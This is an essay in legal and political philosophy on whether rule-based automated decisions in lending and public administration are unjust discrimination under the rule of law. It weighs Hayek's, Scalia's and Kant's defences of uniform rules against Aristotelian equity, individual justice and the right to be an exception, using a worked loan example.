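# Equal treatment and individual circumstances: whether rule-based automated decisions are unjust discrimination under the rule of law

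## Rules, discretion and the question of discrimination

Banks, welfare agencies, immigration offices and courts use software to make or recommend decisions about people. The software applies the same conditions to everyone and ignores other facts, and there is a long-running dispute about whether this is fair. Some philosophers and lawyers think it makes decisions fairer, since it leaves an official no room to favour a friend or punish an enemy. Others reply that giving the same answer to people who differ in ways that matter is unjust and sometimes discriminatory. Both sides appeal to the rule of law, the ideal that people in power should govern by settled public norms and not by their own preferences.

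A hypothetical lender uses an automated system that refuses anyone with under 24 months' continuous employment. Three people apply, each eight months into a job. The first is a man who drifts from job to job. The second is a woman back from maternity leave, which the system counts as a break in employment. The third spent a year in treatment for cancer, recovered and went back to work. The system refuses all three, and it is so simple that a clerk with a checklist would turn away the same people.

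### Rules, standards and discretion

The lender is using a rule, a norm that fixes the outcome in advance from a few stated facts. It could instead have used a standard, such as "lend to those likely to repay", which states an aim and leaves its application to whoever decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) gives the example of driving, where a numerical speed limit is a rule and a duty to drive at a "reasonable" speed is a standard. Discretion is a decider's authority to choose among outcomes in a particular case. Every standard involves some discretion, because somebody has to judge what "likely" or "reasonable" means. A rule can also be combined with discretion, as it would be if the lender let branch managers waive the 24-month requirement.

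*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes how "street-level bureaucrats", the officials who deal with the public directly, apply policies with vague and conflicting goals. Discretion lets them fit a decision to the person in front of them, but it also lets unelected officials treat people in biased or arbitrary ways. Preventing this is a strong motive for governments to adopt algorithms. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, give the example of police searches on "reasonable suspicion". Because the standard is vague, the authorities who review a search often defer to the officer, so whether an officer searches someone depends a good deal on that officer's will.

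Rules go wrong in a different way, by fitting their purpose imperfectly. The lender presumably wants to avoid bad debts, but length of employment is only a rough guide to who will default. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and 200 of them have under 24 months' employment. Of those 200, 60 (30%) would default, compared with 40 (5%) of the other 800. Short employment then carries six times the risk, yet 140 of the 200 people the lender refuses would have repaid. The rule is over-inclusive in those 140 cases, because refusing them does not help the lender avoid bad debts. It is under-inclusive in the 40 cases where the lender approves someone who will default, perhaps a man with nine years at a firm that is about to close.

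Moving the cutoff changes the balance between the two errors. If the lender lowers it to 12 months, 90 applicants fall below it, of whom 36 would default. The lender now wrongly refuses 54 people instead of 140, but wrongly approves 64 instead of 40. No cutoff eliminates both errors, because length of employment never separates good borrowers from bad ones perfectly. So a generalisation can be sound and useful to a lender and still be wrong about most of the people it counts against. The woman and the recovered patient are probably among the 140 wrongly refused under the original cutoff, and as far as the lender knows, the drifter may be too.

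### Like cases and unlike cases

The oldest principle in this area is that like cases should get like treatment. Its source is Aristotle, and his version has two halves. Aristotle, in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, traces quarrels both to equals who receive unequal shares and to unequals who receive equal ones. He describes a just distribution as a proportion: person A stands to person B as A's share stands to B's share. In modern notation,

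share of A ÷ share of B = merit of A ÷ merit of B.

Aristotle himself points out a gap in the formula. Everyone agrees that shares should follow merit, but they disagree about what merit is. Democrats identify it with free status, oligarchs with wealth or noble birth, and aristocrats with excellence.

Whether the lender's three applicants are alike also depends on what is compared. If the measure is months in work, they are equal, and refusing all three is just. But they probably differ in their prospects of repaying, and they do differ in the reason for their break from work, since nobody chooses cancer. A defender and a critic of the rule can therefore both sincerely say that they are treating like cases alike.

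Aristotle, in *Politics*, goes some way towards filling the gap. If any difference at all could ground a claim, he argues, then height or complexion would entitle people to a greater share of political rights. His test comes from the arts. The best flute should go to the best flute player, even if another player is better born or better looking, because birth and beauty do not improve the playing. The purpose of the thing being shared out tells us which differences count. Applied to loans, this seems to favour the critic: what counts is the ability to repay, and months of employment are only evidence of it. But the lender cannot observe ability to repay. An interview would yield evidence as well, possibly worse evidence, and the two sides are then arguing about which evidence to admit and who should weigh it. (Aristotle also wanted judges to correct a general law in the odd case that it gets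 wrong, which he called equity.)

Critics call both capricious officials and rigid machines "arbitrary", but the word has two senses. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) takes this distinction from the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman. A decision can be arbitrary because the decider is inconsistent, or because the basis for the decision makes no sense. A coach who always picks a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes is arbitrary only in the second sense. Automating the coach's method would make the selection more consistent without giving it a better basis.

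### The rule of law

In 1964 the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in *The Morality of Law*, set out eight principles that a system of rules must largely satisfy if it is to work as law. They remain the usual starting point for accounts of the rule of law:

- Generality: officials decide by rules, and do not settle each case as it comes.
- Publicity: people can find out what the rules are.
- Prospectivity: a rule applies to what people do after its making.
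- Clarity: people can understand the rules.
- Consistency: no rule demands what another forbids.
- Possibility: the rules ask nothing that people are unable to do.
- Stability: the rules hold still long enough for people to plan by them.
- Congruence: officials act on the rules they have announced.

If the lender publishes its 24-month rule and sticks to it, it does well on this list. The recovered patient might object that the rule requires the impossible, because they could not work during treatment. That argument probably fails, because the lender is setting a condition for getting a loan, not ordering anyone to work.

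Congruence bears most directly on automation. Tasioulas argues in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* that people cannot guide their conduct by the announced rules if officials decide by different ones. Fuller thought congruence the most complex of his eight principles, and Tasioulas quotes his list of what can destroy it, including bribery, prejudice, indifference, stupidity and mistaken interpretation. Software does not take bribes or hold grudges, so the case for automation looks strongest here.

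An automated system can also apply a misinterpreted rule consistently. Suppose the lender's published terms ask for 24 months' continuous employment with any employer, and a programmer writes the condition as 24 months with the current employer. The system will refuse everyone who has changed jobs in the past 24 months, under a rule that nobody announced. The error will affect every applicant, whereas an official's misreading usually affects only that official's cases. Barocas and colleagues warn of this kind of error in turning policy into code, and add that where a policy is vague, programmers may settle its meaning themselves.

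Legal writers also describe congruence in ways that give different answers in hard cases. Fuller titles his section on it "Congruence between Official Action and Declared Rule", while *Declaring Law* (2025), a law review article, summarises the principle as administering rules consistently with their purpose. The refusal of the recovered patient matches the declared rule exactly, but whether it matches the purpose is doubtful if the purpose is to lend to people who will repay. Much of the dispute about automated decisions is over whether officials owe the public consistency with the declared rule or with its purpose.

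Fuller was writing about law, and a private lender's terms are not law. Governments often have a legal duty to show a rational basis for their decisions, while private firms, as Barocas and colleagues note, are often free to decide badly or even arbitrarily. Some theorists extend the rule of law to private power, especially that of employers, but this extension is fairly new. For questions about the rule of law, it is safer to change the example to a public agency running a loan scheme on the same terms.

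### Thin and thick conceptions

Fuller's eight principles concern the form of rules and how officials apply them, and they place almost no limits on what the rules contain. Philosophers call an account of the rule of law with only such requirements thin, or formal. A thick, or substantive, account adds requirements about content, most often respect for human rights.

*Formal and Substantive Conceptions of the Rule of Law*, by Craig, presents the case for the thin view through the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz argued that if the rule of law meant the rule of good law, explaining it would require a complete social philosophy, and the term would have no useful function because we already have words for justice, equality and rights. He accepted that, on his view, a regime with morally objectionable laws can satisfy the rule of law. The British judge Tom Bingham disagreed. He held that a state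 that savagely persecutes part of its people does not observe the rule of law, however carefully it drafts and follows the statutes that authorize the persecution.

"Equality before the law" can fall on either side of this divide. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) quotes the European Commission's 2020 list of rule-of-law principles, which includes the phrase. It can mean simply that the same courts and rules bind everyone. Craig reads the Victorian jurist A. V. Dicey, who made the phrase famous, in roughly this way, and observes that such equality is compatible with a law that provides unequally for different groups. A more demanding reading requires a principle for judging when different groups may face different rules. The employment rule easily satisfies the first reading. The second requires deciding whether a woman back from maternity leave should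 face the same 24 months as a man who keeps quitting.

There is also a procedural strand, which does not belong clearly to either side. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that Fuller's list of formal requirements should be joined by a list of procedures, including a hearing at which people can put their case and challenge the evidence against them. These procedures would not restrict the content of the lender's rule, but they would require that the recovered patient have a chance to explain the missing year. The lender's system as described does not provide one.

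### Coded rules and learned scores

Nothing so far depends on machine learning. The lender's system is a coded rule, meaning that people wrote its conditions and a computer applies them. Such a system typically fails because it has no place for a fact its makers did not foresee. Barocas and colleagues cite an automated assessment of sick people's eligibility for a state-provided caregiver, in which one field asked about foot problems. An assessor recorded no foot problems for one person because that person was an amputee. The recovered patient's difficulty is similar, though less absurd, because the lender's form has a box for months in work but none for chemotherapy.

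Many lenders and courts use a learned score instead. Developers choose an outcome to predict, such as default within two years, and collect records of past borrowers. A statistical procedure then finds the weights that best predict that outcome. In the simplest kind of model the result is a sum:

score = (w₁ × months employed) + (w₂ × income) + (w₃ × missed payments) + …

A lender that uses a cutoff approves anyone whose score clears it. In their work on government automation, Zalnieriute, Bennett Moses and Williams distinguish preprogrammed rules from rules that a system infers from historic data.

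A learned score is as uniform as a coded rule, since it applies the same weights and cutoff to every applicant. The two differ in where their conditions come from. People still choose the learned score's target, inputs and cutoff, but nobody decided how many points an applicant should lose for having spent only eight months in a job. The woman back from maternity leave may fall below the cutoff without failing any single condition, because her short employment lowers her score a little and her reduced savings lower it further.

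This makes Fuller's principles hard to apply. The lender can announce that it lends to people likely to repay, but that is a standard, and an applicant cannot use it to predict the system's decision. The lender could publish the model's weights, but in a large model these would mean very little to most readers. It is also hard to test whether decisions match a declared rule when the lender has declared only an aim.

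Scores may reduce over-inclusion, but they do not eliminate it. They sort people into finer groups, and each person's score still depends on the group's record. Barocas and colleagues describe a highly skilled driver whose insurer charges more because other owners of bright red sports cars have had more accidents. More data might have separated this driver from the others, but some grouping always remains because predictions from past cases rely on other people's records.

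### Three questions

The question of whether rule-based automated decisions are unjust discrimination under the rule of law combines three others: whether the decision is discrimination, whether it is unjust, and whether it violates the rule of law. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that whether a system should hold power over people at all comes before how fairly it uses that power, and that debating fairness alone concedes the power without argument. That is a fair warning, but the three questions remain, because a lender or agency entitled to decide can still decide badly.

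On a thick conception, questions about the rule of law, justice and discrimination overlap, since a discriminatory law may violate the rule of law for that reason alone. On a thin conception they are entirely separate, and evidence about one may be no evidence about the others. An audit showing that the software follows the published rule exactly would establish congruence between the rule and its application. It would not show whether the rule is just, or whether it indirectly discriminates against women by putting them at an unjustified disadvantage.

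Variations on the loan scheme show that each wrong can occur on its own. In the first, an applicant's employer collapsed because of a director's fraud, and the applicant found new work within a month. The agency refuses the loan under its published rule. Many people would call the refusal unjust, but it has nothing to do with the applicant's race, sex or health, and the agency has followed its own rule.

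Suppose a programmer enters 18 months where the published terms require 24. The agency lends to some people who do not qualify, and they all repay. Nobody has suffered discrimination, and it is hard to find anyone with a complaint of injustice, but while the error lasts the agency is not following the rule it published.

Discrimination without injustice or a breach of the rule of law is the most disputable case. Suppose the agency openly waives the 24-month requirement for women returning from parental leave, to make up for decades in which lenders turned them away. A man returning from the same length of leave is refused because of his sex. Under a law that makes no exception for remedial measures, this is direct discrimination, meaning worse treatment because of a protected characteristic. But the agency announced the waiver and applies it faithfully, and a reasonable person could think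 it just.

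## The case for applying one rule to everyone

The loan agency settled its 24-month rule before the recovered patient applied, and the clerk who works through the checklist cannot change the result. When the agency refuses the patient, therefore, nobody there has made a decision about that patient. Critics object to this indifference, but the economist and political philosopher Friedrich Hayek thought it kept people free.

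### Rules and another person's will

Hayek (1960) argues in *The Constitution of Liberty* that people who obey general rules are not obeying anyone's will, because the lawmaker doesn't know which cases will fall under the rule and the judge who applies it has no choice about the conclusion. He compares such rules to laws of nature. Someone who knows that setting fire to a neighbour's house leads to jail can plan around that fact in much the same way as the fact that a bonfire on the living-room floor will burn the house down.

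Hayek (1944), in *The Road to Serfdom*, had already linked this ignorance of particular cases to impartiality. To be impartial, he wrote, is to have no answer to certain questions, the kind people would toss a coin to settle. A government that can foresee exactly whom a measure will help and whom it will hurt is choosing between those people, whatever its intentions. An official who wrote "24 months" into the loan scheme years ago could not have been choosing to disadvantage this patient.

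This is why Hayek disliked exceptions. He thought it mattered more that a rule always applied than what the rule was, even where people felt the result was unjust. His example, which side of the road people drive on, makes the doctrine look easier than it is, because no driver loses by keeping left instead of right, while a 24-month cutoff always has losers. Hayek accepted that the rule of law produces economic inequality, and claimed only that nobody had designed the inequality to affect particular people in a particular way.

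Hayek held that what a person may do must depend only on circumstances they know or can find out. A coded rule, such as the loan scheme's, meets that condition much more easily than a learned score does.

Hayek valued lawmakers' ignorance of how a rule would affect particular people, but that ignorance is also harder to maintain now than it was in 1944. An agency with records of past applicants can test a proposed rule on them before adopting it, and might find that the rule would refuse women returning from maternity leave at twice the rate of other applicants. By Hayek's reasoning, an agency that then adopts the rule has taken a side. He acknowledged the difficulty, writing that some general laws have obvious short-run effects on particular people, and that the more those effects guide the lawmaker, the more the distinction blurs.

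Hayek was also writing about coercion. An agency that refuses a loan does not force the applicant to do anything. His argument is therefore strongest for automated decisions about fines, taxes and detention.

### Judges who tie their own hands

Antonin Scalia, a justice of the US Supreme Court, defended rules from a judge's point of view. A court can announce a general rule that will settle later cases, or it can decide on the sum of the facts in front of it and leave the next court free. Scalia (1989), in *The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules*, preferred the general rule, though he granted his opponents a good deal at the outset. Every generalisation is to some degree invalid, he wrote, so perfect justice would need courts that no generalisation constrained. (The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer disputes even this, arguing that judgments of individual cases rest on generalisations too.)

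Scalia answered that perfection competes with other values, above all the appearance of equal treatment. Children will accept no television in the afternoon, or no television at all, but they are furious if one of them may watch and the others may not. A court puts the losing party in much the same position when it explains that the earlier case had nine factors and this one has the same nine and one more.

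He also thought that rules improve judges. A judge who announces a rule has to follow it in the next case, even when tempted to decide otherwise. A judge who decides "on balance" stays free to indulge a preference, and outsiders can rarely detect this, because it is very hard to show that two decisions conflict when each rests on the totality of the circumstances.

Rules can also make judges braver. Scalia imagines a convicted felon whom the public hates, and who must go free because the authorities kept the defence lawyer out of an identification line-up. A judge can more easily point to a firm principle from earlier cases than say that, all things considered, this felon should win. This bears on how far we can trust sympathy to correct rules. A loan officer with discretion might well help a cancer survivor, but could also turn away an applicant just out of prison who has an equally good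 explanation for a missing year and much less appeal.

Scalia agreed with Aristotle that people should use personal judgment where nobody can write an exact general rule. His article therefore does not support automating a decision merely because software exists to make it.

### Kant on equity

Immanuel Kant put the case against judicial exceptions more severely. In *The Science of Right*, a work of the 1790s, he discusses a servant whose agreed wages for the year are paid in coin that has since lost value, and a business partner who agreed to an equal share of the profits but did more work than the others and lost more by it. Both appeal to equity, and Kant thinks they have a real claim and are not just asking for kindness. He still holds that a court must turn them away, because the contract gives the judge no basis for calculating how much more they should get, and a judge cannot issue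 an order on indefinite conditions. He calls equity "a dumb goddess" whom a court cannot hear, and considers a court of equity a contradiction.

Kant's position is severe because he defines a right, in the strict sense, as the authority to compel someone else. He defines freedom as independence from compulsion by another's will, so compulsion is legitimate only under a law that binds everyone alike. If the judge makes up a figure for the servant's lost wages, the employer has to pay because of the judge's estimate and not because of any law.

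Madden (2025) points out in *Equity in Kantian Morality* that the servant's claim still has authority in what Kant calls the court of conscience, and that a decent employer who knows the currency has lost value should work out a fair increase and pay it. On Madden's reading, a judge could even tell the employer this, as long as the judge did not order payment.

The recovered patient faces the same problem as the servant. If a court wanted to give credit for the year of treatment, it would have to decide, without guidance from the published rule, whether twelve months of chemotherapy count as twelve months of work, six, or none.

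But Kant made an exception that matters a good deal here. A judge may listen to equity where the judge's own rights are at stake, and his example is the Crown, when people ask it to compensate them for losses they suffered in its service. A public agency lending its own money looks more like the Crown than like a court ruling between an employer and a servant. On Kant's reasoning the agency may waive its rule for the patient, although no court may force it to. His argument therefore supports strict rules for private disputes much better than it supports them for public loans and benefits. (It gets some of its force back if the budget is fixed, since another applicant then pays for the waiver.)

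### Rule by automation

All of these arguments leave a gap, because a person still has to apply the rule. Sparks and Jayaram start from that gap and draw on two theories that define political values by how people stand towards each other. Neo-republicans, of whom the philosopher Philip Pettit is the best known, understand freedom as the absence of domination. Their standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave is still unfree, because everything depends on the master staying kind. Social egalitarians similarly understand equality as the absence of social hierarchy.

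The argument about freedom runs as follows:

1. One agent dominates another by having an uncontrolled power to interfere intentionally in the other's choices.
2. The rule of law reduces domination, because officials who must follow the law are not acting on their own will.
3. Laws do not apply themselves. An official has to decide which law fits, what it means and what it requires, and to that extent the citizen still depends on the official's will.
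4. An automated system has no will and no intentions, so it cannot dominate anybody.
5. Automating the application of the law therefore removes domination that the law leaves in place, and realises the rule of law more completely.

Pettit thinks official discretion is harmless if people can contest decisions and punish abuse, officials meet local standards of trust, citizens have equal influence over the laws, and the laws rest on reasons that everyone can accept. On his view, a person who loses under those conditions has had "tough luck". Sparks and Jayaram answer with the example of police searches, where people still depend on an officer's will, whether the officer means well or ill. They add that Pettit's conditions, especially trust, are hard to meet in practice. Pettit could still say that government needs some discretion and that citizens would dominate each other without it. They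 reply that automation makes much of this discretion unnecessary.

Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test", under which people are free when they can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. Automation does well on this test because the outcome of an application doesn't depend on anyone's mood or on how polite the applicant was.

The argument about equality is similar. Officials who interpret the law in bad faith, to serve their own ends, set themselves above the public. A badly designed system may interpret the law unreasonably, but it has no ends of its own to serve. Sparks and Jayaram draw on the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who sees an advantage in laws inherited from earlier generations because the dead cannot be anyone's social superiors. They apply the same reasoning to software.

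One objection is that software carries out the will of whoever commissioned it. Sparks and Jayaram reply first that general criteria fixed in advance are better than power exercised case by case, even when the powerful write the criteria. They quote the political theorist Frank Lovett, who observes that under public rules the members of a subordinate group at least know what to expect and don't have to seek anyone's favour.

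They concede that this would not satisfy most neo-republicans, so they add conditions. The people's representatives, or their delegates, should adopt the system. Citizens should be able to contest its decisions, and it should give weight only to factors that all can accept. They say a bank's loan algorithm would fail these conditions if customers had no say in who runs the bank and could not challenge the result. The argument therefore does not support the private lender with the 24-month rule, though it might support a public loan scheme.

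Sparks and Jayaram end with a doubt about their own case. They suspect that most people would feel uneasy about a machine sending them to prison, even if the sentence were perfectly just. They consider whether this is because a judge, unlike a machine, could in principle trade places with the defendant. But judges rarely do so, and that explanation would therefore count against much of human justice too.

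Sparks and Jayaram prefer the explanation that people can judge their judges in return. People can blame and resent an official, and the official can feel it, which gives the public some influence over how the law applies to them. They can sensibly criticise software, but not resent it. They could blame its designer, but the designer may be able to say that nobody could have foreseen the case. Sparks and Jayaram compare a marriage in which the couple share every decision equally but neither cares about the other's reproaches. Such a marriage lacks something, but they are not sure that a society people can only complain to lacks the same thing, since a society is not a marriage.

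This doubt may be more serious than they allow. They want to end people's dependence on an official's will, but if the doubt is right, another remedy might be to make officials depend on the public in return. How well that would work depends on how exposed officials are to the public's reaction. A village constable has to live among the people he searches, but an immigration caseworker who decides on paper may never learn that an applicant resents the decision.

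In *Navigating the Tension Between the Rule of Law and Judicial Discretion*, Simon (2026) expresses similar reservations about robot judges in trial courts. Simon accepts that they might one day treat like cases alike, but thinks this would not justify depriving litigants of the procedural justice and equitable problem-solving that lead people to accept a legal system.

### Planning, checking and pleading

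Predictability is a reason to favour rules even for people who care nothing for theories of domination. An applicant eight months into a job can tell from the published rule that she will be refused today but accepted in sixteen months if she keeps the job. Under a standard such as "lend to those likely to repay", she could find out only by applying. Scalia thought that even a bad rule was sometimes better than none. He recalls a story that the emperor Nero had his edicts posted high on columns so that they would be harder to read and easier to break. Sparks and Jayaram claim predictability only for automated systems that are transparent enough.

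Predictability helps people most when they can act on it. A worker who knows the rule can put off changing jobs until the loan comes through, but the recovered patient could not have avoided falling ill by knowing the rule.

Published criteria also give outsiders something to check. An auditor could take 1,000 files from the loan scheme, count the months in each, and list every decision that departs from the rule. Auditing "likely to repay" would take a second opinion on every file, and where the two opinions differed it would not be clear which was wrong. (Rules may also leave officials with less to sell for a bribe and less room to disagree with each other, but those are claims that need evidence.)

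Discretion favours applicants who plead their case well, which is perhaps the point that critics of rules most often overlook. Suppose two applicants have each lost a year to cancer. The first writes a fluent letter, encloses a consultant's report and telephones the branch manager. The second speaks little English, finds the illness embarrassing and just fills in the form. A manager who is free to consider personal circumstances will mostly consider those of the first applicant. The 24-month rule excludes both, which is at least even-handed. An exception written into the rule, counting months of documented treatment as months of work, would be better because it would help both. The second applicant would still need to find the documents, so being articulate would remain an advantage, though a smaller one.

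### What rules cost

Governments also choose rules to save money. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis, finds that the costs fall at different times. Rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to work out the right answer in advance. Standards cost more to use, because individuals have to work out what the law requires of them, and adjudicators have to do it again afterwards. If F is the fixed cost of setting up each approach and c is the cost of deciding one case, a rule is cheaper overall when

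number of cases > (F for the rule − F for the standard) ÷ (c for the standard − c for the rule).

Suppose the agency would spend $200,000 on researching, writing and coding its rule, or $20,000 on guidance for a standard. Deciding each application would then cost $2 under the rule and $60 under the standard. The rule becomes cheaper at about 3,100 applications (180,000 ÷ 58). With 500 applications, the agency would spend $201,000 on the rule and $50,000 on the standard. With 50,000, it would spend $300,000 on the rule and just over $3 million on the standard. Rules therefore suit decisions that recur in large numbers, which are the ones agencies most want to automate.

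The calculations so far leave out the cost of mistakes. The 24-month rule wrongly refused 140 of every 1,000 applicants. If caseworkers could avoid half of those refusals without making new errors, and each wrongful refusal costs the applicant $1,000, their judgment would save applicants an average of $70 per application, more than the $58 that the rule saves the agency. An agency that considers only its own budget will still choose the rule, because applicants bear the cost of wrongful refusals.

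Kaplow also separates two questions that people often confuse. One is whether the law's content is set before or after people act, and the other is how detailed the law is. A rule can be detailed, and an official can apply a standard crudely. Much of the complaint against the 24-month rule is about its crudeness, which a more detailed rule with provisions for illness and parental leave would address.

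Automation strengthens this point, since software can apply a checklist of 200 conditions faster than a clerk can. The time it takes to apply a detailed rule is therefore a weaker excuse for a crude one than it used to be. But somebody still has to think of each exception beforehand, and applicants may struggle to understand a rule with 200 conditions.

### Where the discretion goes

Taking discretion away from the front desk moves it elsewhere in the agency. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe large public agencies where street-level officials had vanished from some fields, and system analysts and software designers had become the key actors. In the loan agency, caseworkers used to decide whether maternity leave interrupts a period of employment, whether two part-time jobs add up to one full-time job, and whether unpaid training counts.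 An analyst now decides these points when writing the system's specification.

*AI the Rule of Law and Algorithmic Rule by Law*, a post on a constitutional law blog, warns that automated decisions may produce a "rule of coders". Civil servants have professional duties to serve the public interest, which system designers may not share. Coders also exercise their discretion centrally and in advance, so nobody weighs the law's competing aims against the facts of a particular case.

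This weakens the argument for automation but does not defeat it. An analyst who has never heard of the recovered patient cannot do them a favour or hold a grudge against them, and Lovett's point about not having to curry favour still holds. But an analyst who can change the settings next week, and can see from the data which groups a change will harm, has considerable power over those groups. The domination that Sparks and Jayaram hoped to remove may return through this power over groups unless their conditions about contestability and public control are met in practice.

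Applying an unjust rule equally to everyone also does nothing to improve it. Sparks and Jayaram discuss caste systems, where the wrong lies less in the whims of the upper castes than in rules that give the lower castes an inferior place. Software could apply such rules flawlessly, and might even make matters worse because, unlike a kind official, it cannot quietly bend a cruel rule.

Hayek admitted in *The Constitution of Liberty* that general rules could restrict liberty severely, but thought this unlikely if the rules bound the people who made them and nobody could grant exceptions. That safeguard is weak for many automated decisions. The officials who write a 24-month rule probably have secure jobs, and those who write asylum rules will almost certainly never apply for asylum.

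Hayek also had a test for rules that single out a class of people. If most people inside and outside the class favour the distinction, he thought it was probably fair. If only those outside favour it, he called it discrimination. Most women back from maternity leave would presumably disagree that the leave should count as a break in employment. So even a committed believer in general rules has grounds to object to that part of the lender's rule.

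Defenders of rules have a good reply to both worries. A choice made once and in public is easier to contest than thousands made in private. Suppose the specification counts maternity leave as a break. One refused applicant can challenge the published rule in court, and if she wins, the agency has to correct it for everybody. If instead 300 caseworkers each mark down returning mothers a little, perhaps without noticing, each woman would have to show that her caseworker would have approved a similar man, and winning might not help the other women.

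The reply works only if the choice is public, and there is evidence that it often is not. *The Inscrutable Code?*, a paper on automated decisions in British public administration, finds that these systems get too little public scrutiny before and after deployment. It proposes mandatory impact assessments and audits so that Parliament and the courts can scrutinize the systems better. In a Dutch law journal, van Eck, Bovens and Zouridis (2018) conclude that the hierarchical, judicial and political controls from the time when street-level officials made the decisions are no longer enough.

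Publishing the headline rule is not enough either. If the agency announces "24 months' continuous employment" but does not publish the specification, a woman back from maternity leave will learn that she fell short of 24 months, but perhaps not that somebody chose to count her leave against her.

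## The case for judging each person's circumstances

Suppose the recovered patient had worked for one firm for nine years before falling ill. Whoever wrote "24 months' continuous employment" probably wasn't thinking of someone like this. If the full specification were published, the patient would know why the application failed, but it would still fail. Aristotle thought an official should depart from a rule's wording when its author didn't have the case in mind, and critics of rigid rules still start from his reasons.

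### Aristotle on equity

In the chapter *Of equity*, in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle notes that people praise both justice and equity, yet if the two differ, it seems that one of them can't be good. He answers that equity is a kind of justice, and a better kind than following the law to the letter. Lawmakers have to write in general terms, but on some matters no general statement is right every time, so they settle for what holds in most cases, knowing that it will fail in others. Aristotle attributes these failures to the variety of human affairs, not to the lawmakers or the law.

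Aristotle argues that when a case is an exception to the law, the person deciding it should correct the omission as the lawmaker would have done if present. He compares this to the leaden rule used by builders on Lesbos, a soft measuring strip that bent to the shape of each stone.

His test gives officials discretion but also limits it. They have to ask what the 24-month rule's author would have said about nine years of steady employment followed by cancer, not what they themselves would like to do. That is fairly easy to answer here, because the rule uses employment as evidence of reliability, and the nine years are much better evidence than the last eight months.

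Scholars disagree about how far the test reaches. On a common reading, which the legal philosopher John Gardner defends, judges may depart from a law whenever it conflicts with justice. Beever (2004), in *Aristotle on Equity, Law, and Justice*, objects that Aristotle also warned against changing laws lightly and distinguished judges, who go by the law, from arbitrators, who go by equity. Neither point makes much sense if judges can set the law aside whenever it is unjust.

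Beever thinks that equity in court serves only to carry out what the lawmaker intended. Aristotle's example is a law on wounding in which the lawmaker could not list every weapon. A man who hits someone while wearing a ring is guilty under the law's wording, but the lawmaker never meant it to apply to him.

The choice of reading matters to the lender's applicants. If whoever wrote the rule overlooked illness, the patient should succeed on either reading. But if they considered illness and decided to ignore it, perhaps because checking medical records costs too much, Beever's judge could do nothing for the patient, while Gardner's still might. The woman back from maternity leave has a weaker case, because somebody chose to count her leave as a break. Unless that person misunderstood what the agency wanted, she can't say that the lawmaker overlooked cases like hers, so she has to argue that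 the choice itself was wrong.

A man who drifts from job to job gets no relief under equity, because he is the kind of applicant the rule's author had in mind. Yet 140 of the 200 applicants with short employment would have repaid, and he may be one of them.

### Individual justice

A more demanding ideal would help him. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, calls it individual justice, which means deciding about people on their own qualities and circumstances, not on generalisations about groups they belong to. German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case. Individual justice would give every applicant the attention that equity reserves for exceptions to a rule.

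Individual justice is a different value from consistency. Whether an agency did individual justice to the patient depends only on how it handled the patient's file, but an auditor has to compare at least two files to find out whether the agency is consistent. An agency can have either without the other. The 24-month rule is perfectly consistent but ignores almost everything about the applicants. Two conscientious caseworkers might reach opposite conclusions on nearly identical files. Both applicants would then have received individual attention, but one would have good reason to feel aggrieved.

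Computer scientists use the similar term "individual fairness" for measures that require similar outcomes for people who are similar by a chosen metric. Binns points out that this differs from individual justice because it also judges people by the records of others who share their features.

Individual justice also differs from accuracy. Sabera argues in *Beyond "Fairness"* that predictive tools in criminal justice infringe a right to be treated as an individual, and that making them fairer or more accurate would not cure this. But if a score is right about 95% of applicants and a patient, attentive caseworker is right about 85%, preferring the caseworker for the sake of individual justice means asking 10 more people in every 100 to put up with a wrong decision.

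*Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice, which means assessing a case without comparing it to earlier ones or generalising from them. On this view, a learned score can't do this because its weights come from earlier cases, and a coded rule can't because it uses only the facts its authors listed. A person can consider information the system leaves out and think about mitigating circumstances in ways nobody programmed.

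Binns also worries that, in practice, human attention may be spread unevenly. Suppose the agency can't afford to have someone read every file, and sends caseworkers only the applicants with 18 to 24 months' employment. It is then using a rule to decide who deserves individual justice, and the patient, at eight months, is refused automatically while people with much weaker cases get a hearing.

European data protection law has nevertheless adopted a right to a human decision, and American law is moving the same way, though no jurisdiction has defined the right precisely (Huq, 2020, *A Right to a Human Decision*).

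### The right to be an exception

In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) propose a more modest requirement that a machine could in principle satisfy. A decision-maker may not presume that a data-driven rule suits the person being judged. Before harming someone, the decision-maker must take care to rule out that the person is an exception, and must take more care when the harm is greater.

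Some supporters of individual assessment think people who are exceptions to scores learned from data need special protection, partly because those scores rely on averages. Developers usually choose the weights that give the smallest average error, then report accuracy, which is another average. Human employers generalise too, but they make different mistakes from one another, so a CV that puts off one may appeal to the next. If many employers buy the same software, it can reject the same person repeatedly.

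The patient could be an exception for several reasons. The lender's records may include very few cancer survivors. The model may be too simple, fitting a straight line where the real relationship is curved. The records may come from a place or period with different patterns. Or the form may not record why someone stopped working, so the model has no data to distinguish the patient from the drifter.

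The natural remedy is to add more inputs, which Cen and Raghavan call individualisation. A question about the reason for the gap would deal with the last of these problems. But each new input also leaves fewer past borrowers to compare an applicant with. Suppose the lender has records of 10,000 borrowers and sorts them by ten yes-or-no questions. There are 1,024 possible sets of answers, so an applicant has about ten exact matches if the borrowers are evenly spread. With twenty questions there are over a million sets of answers, and most applicants have no match at all. (Real models cope by borrowing information from partial matches, which means generalising again.)

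Even unlimited data would leave some doubt. Cen and Raghavan distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more information can reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which no information available at the time could remove. Nobody can know today whether the patient's new employer will lose its largest customer next spring. The records are also incomplete, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

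They also make a moral argument, using college admissions as an example. Applicants are free to do better than earlier students who resembled them. Judging applicants by a prediction holds them responsible for those students' results, however close the resemblance.

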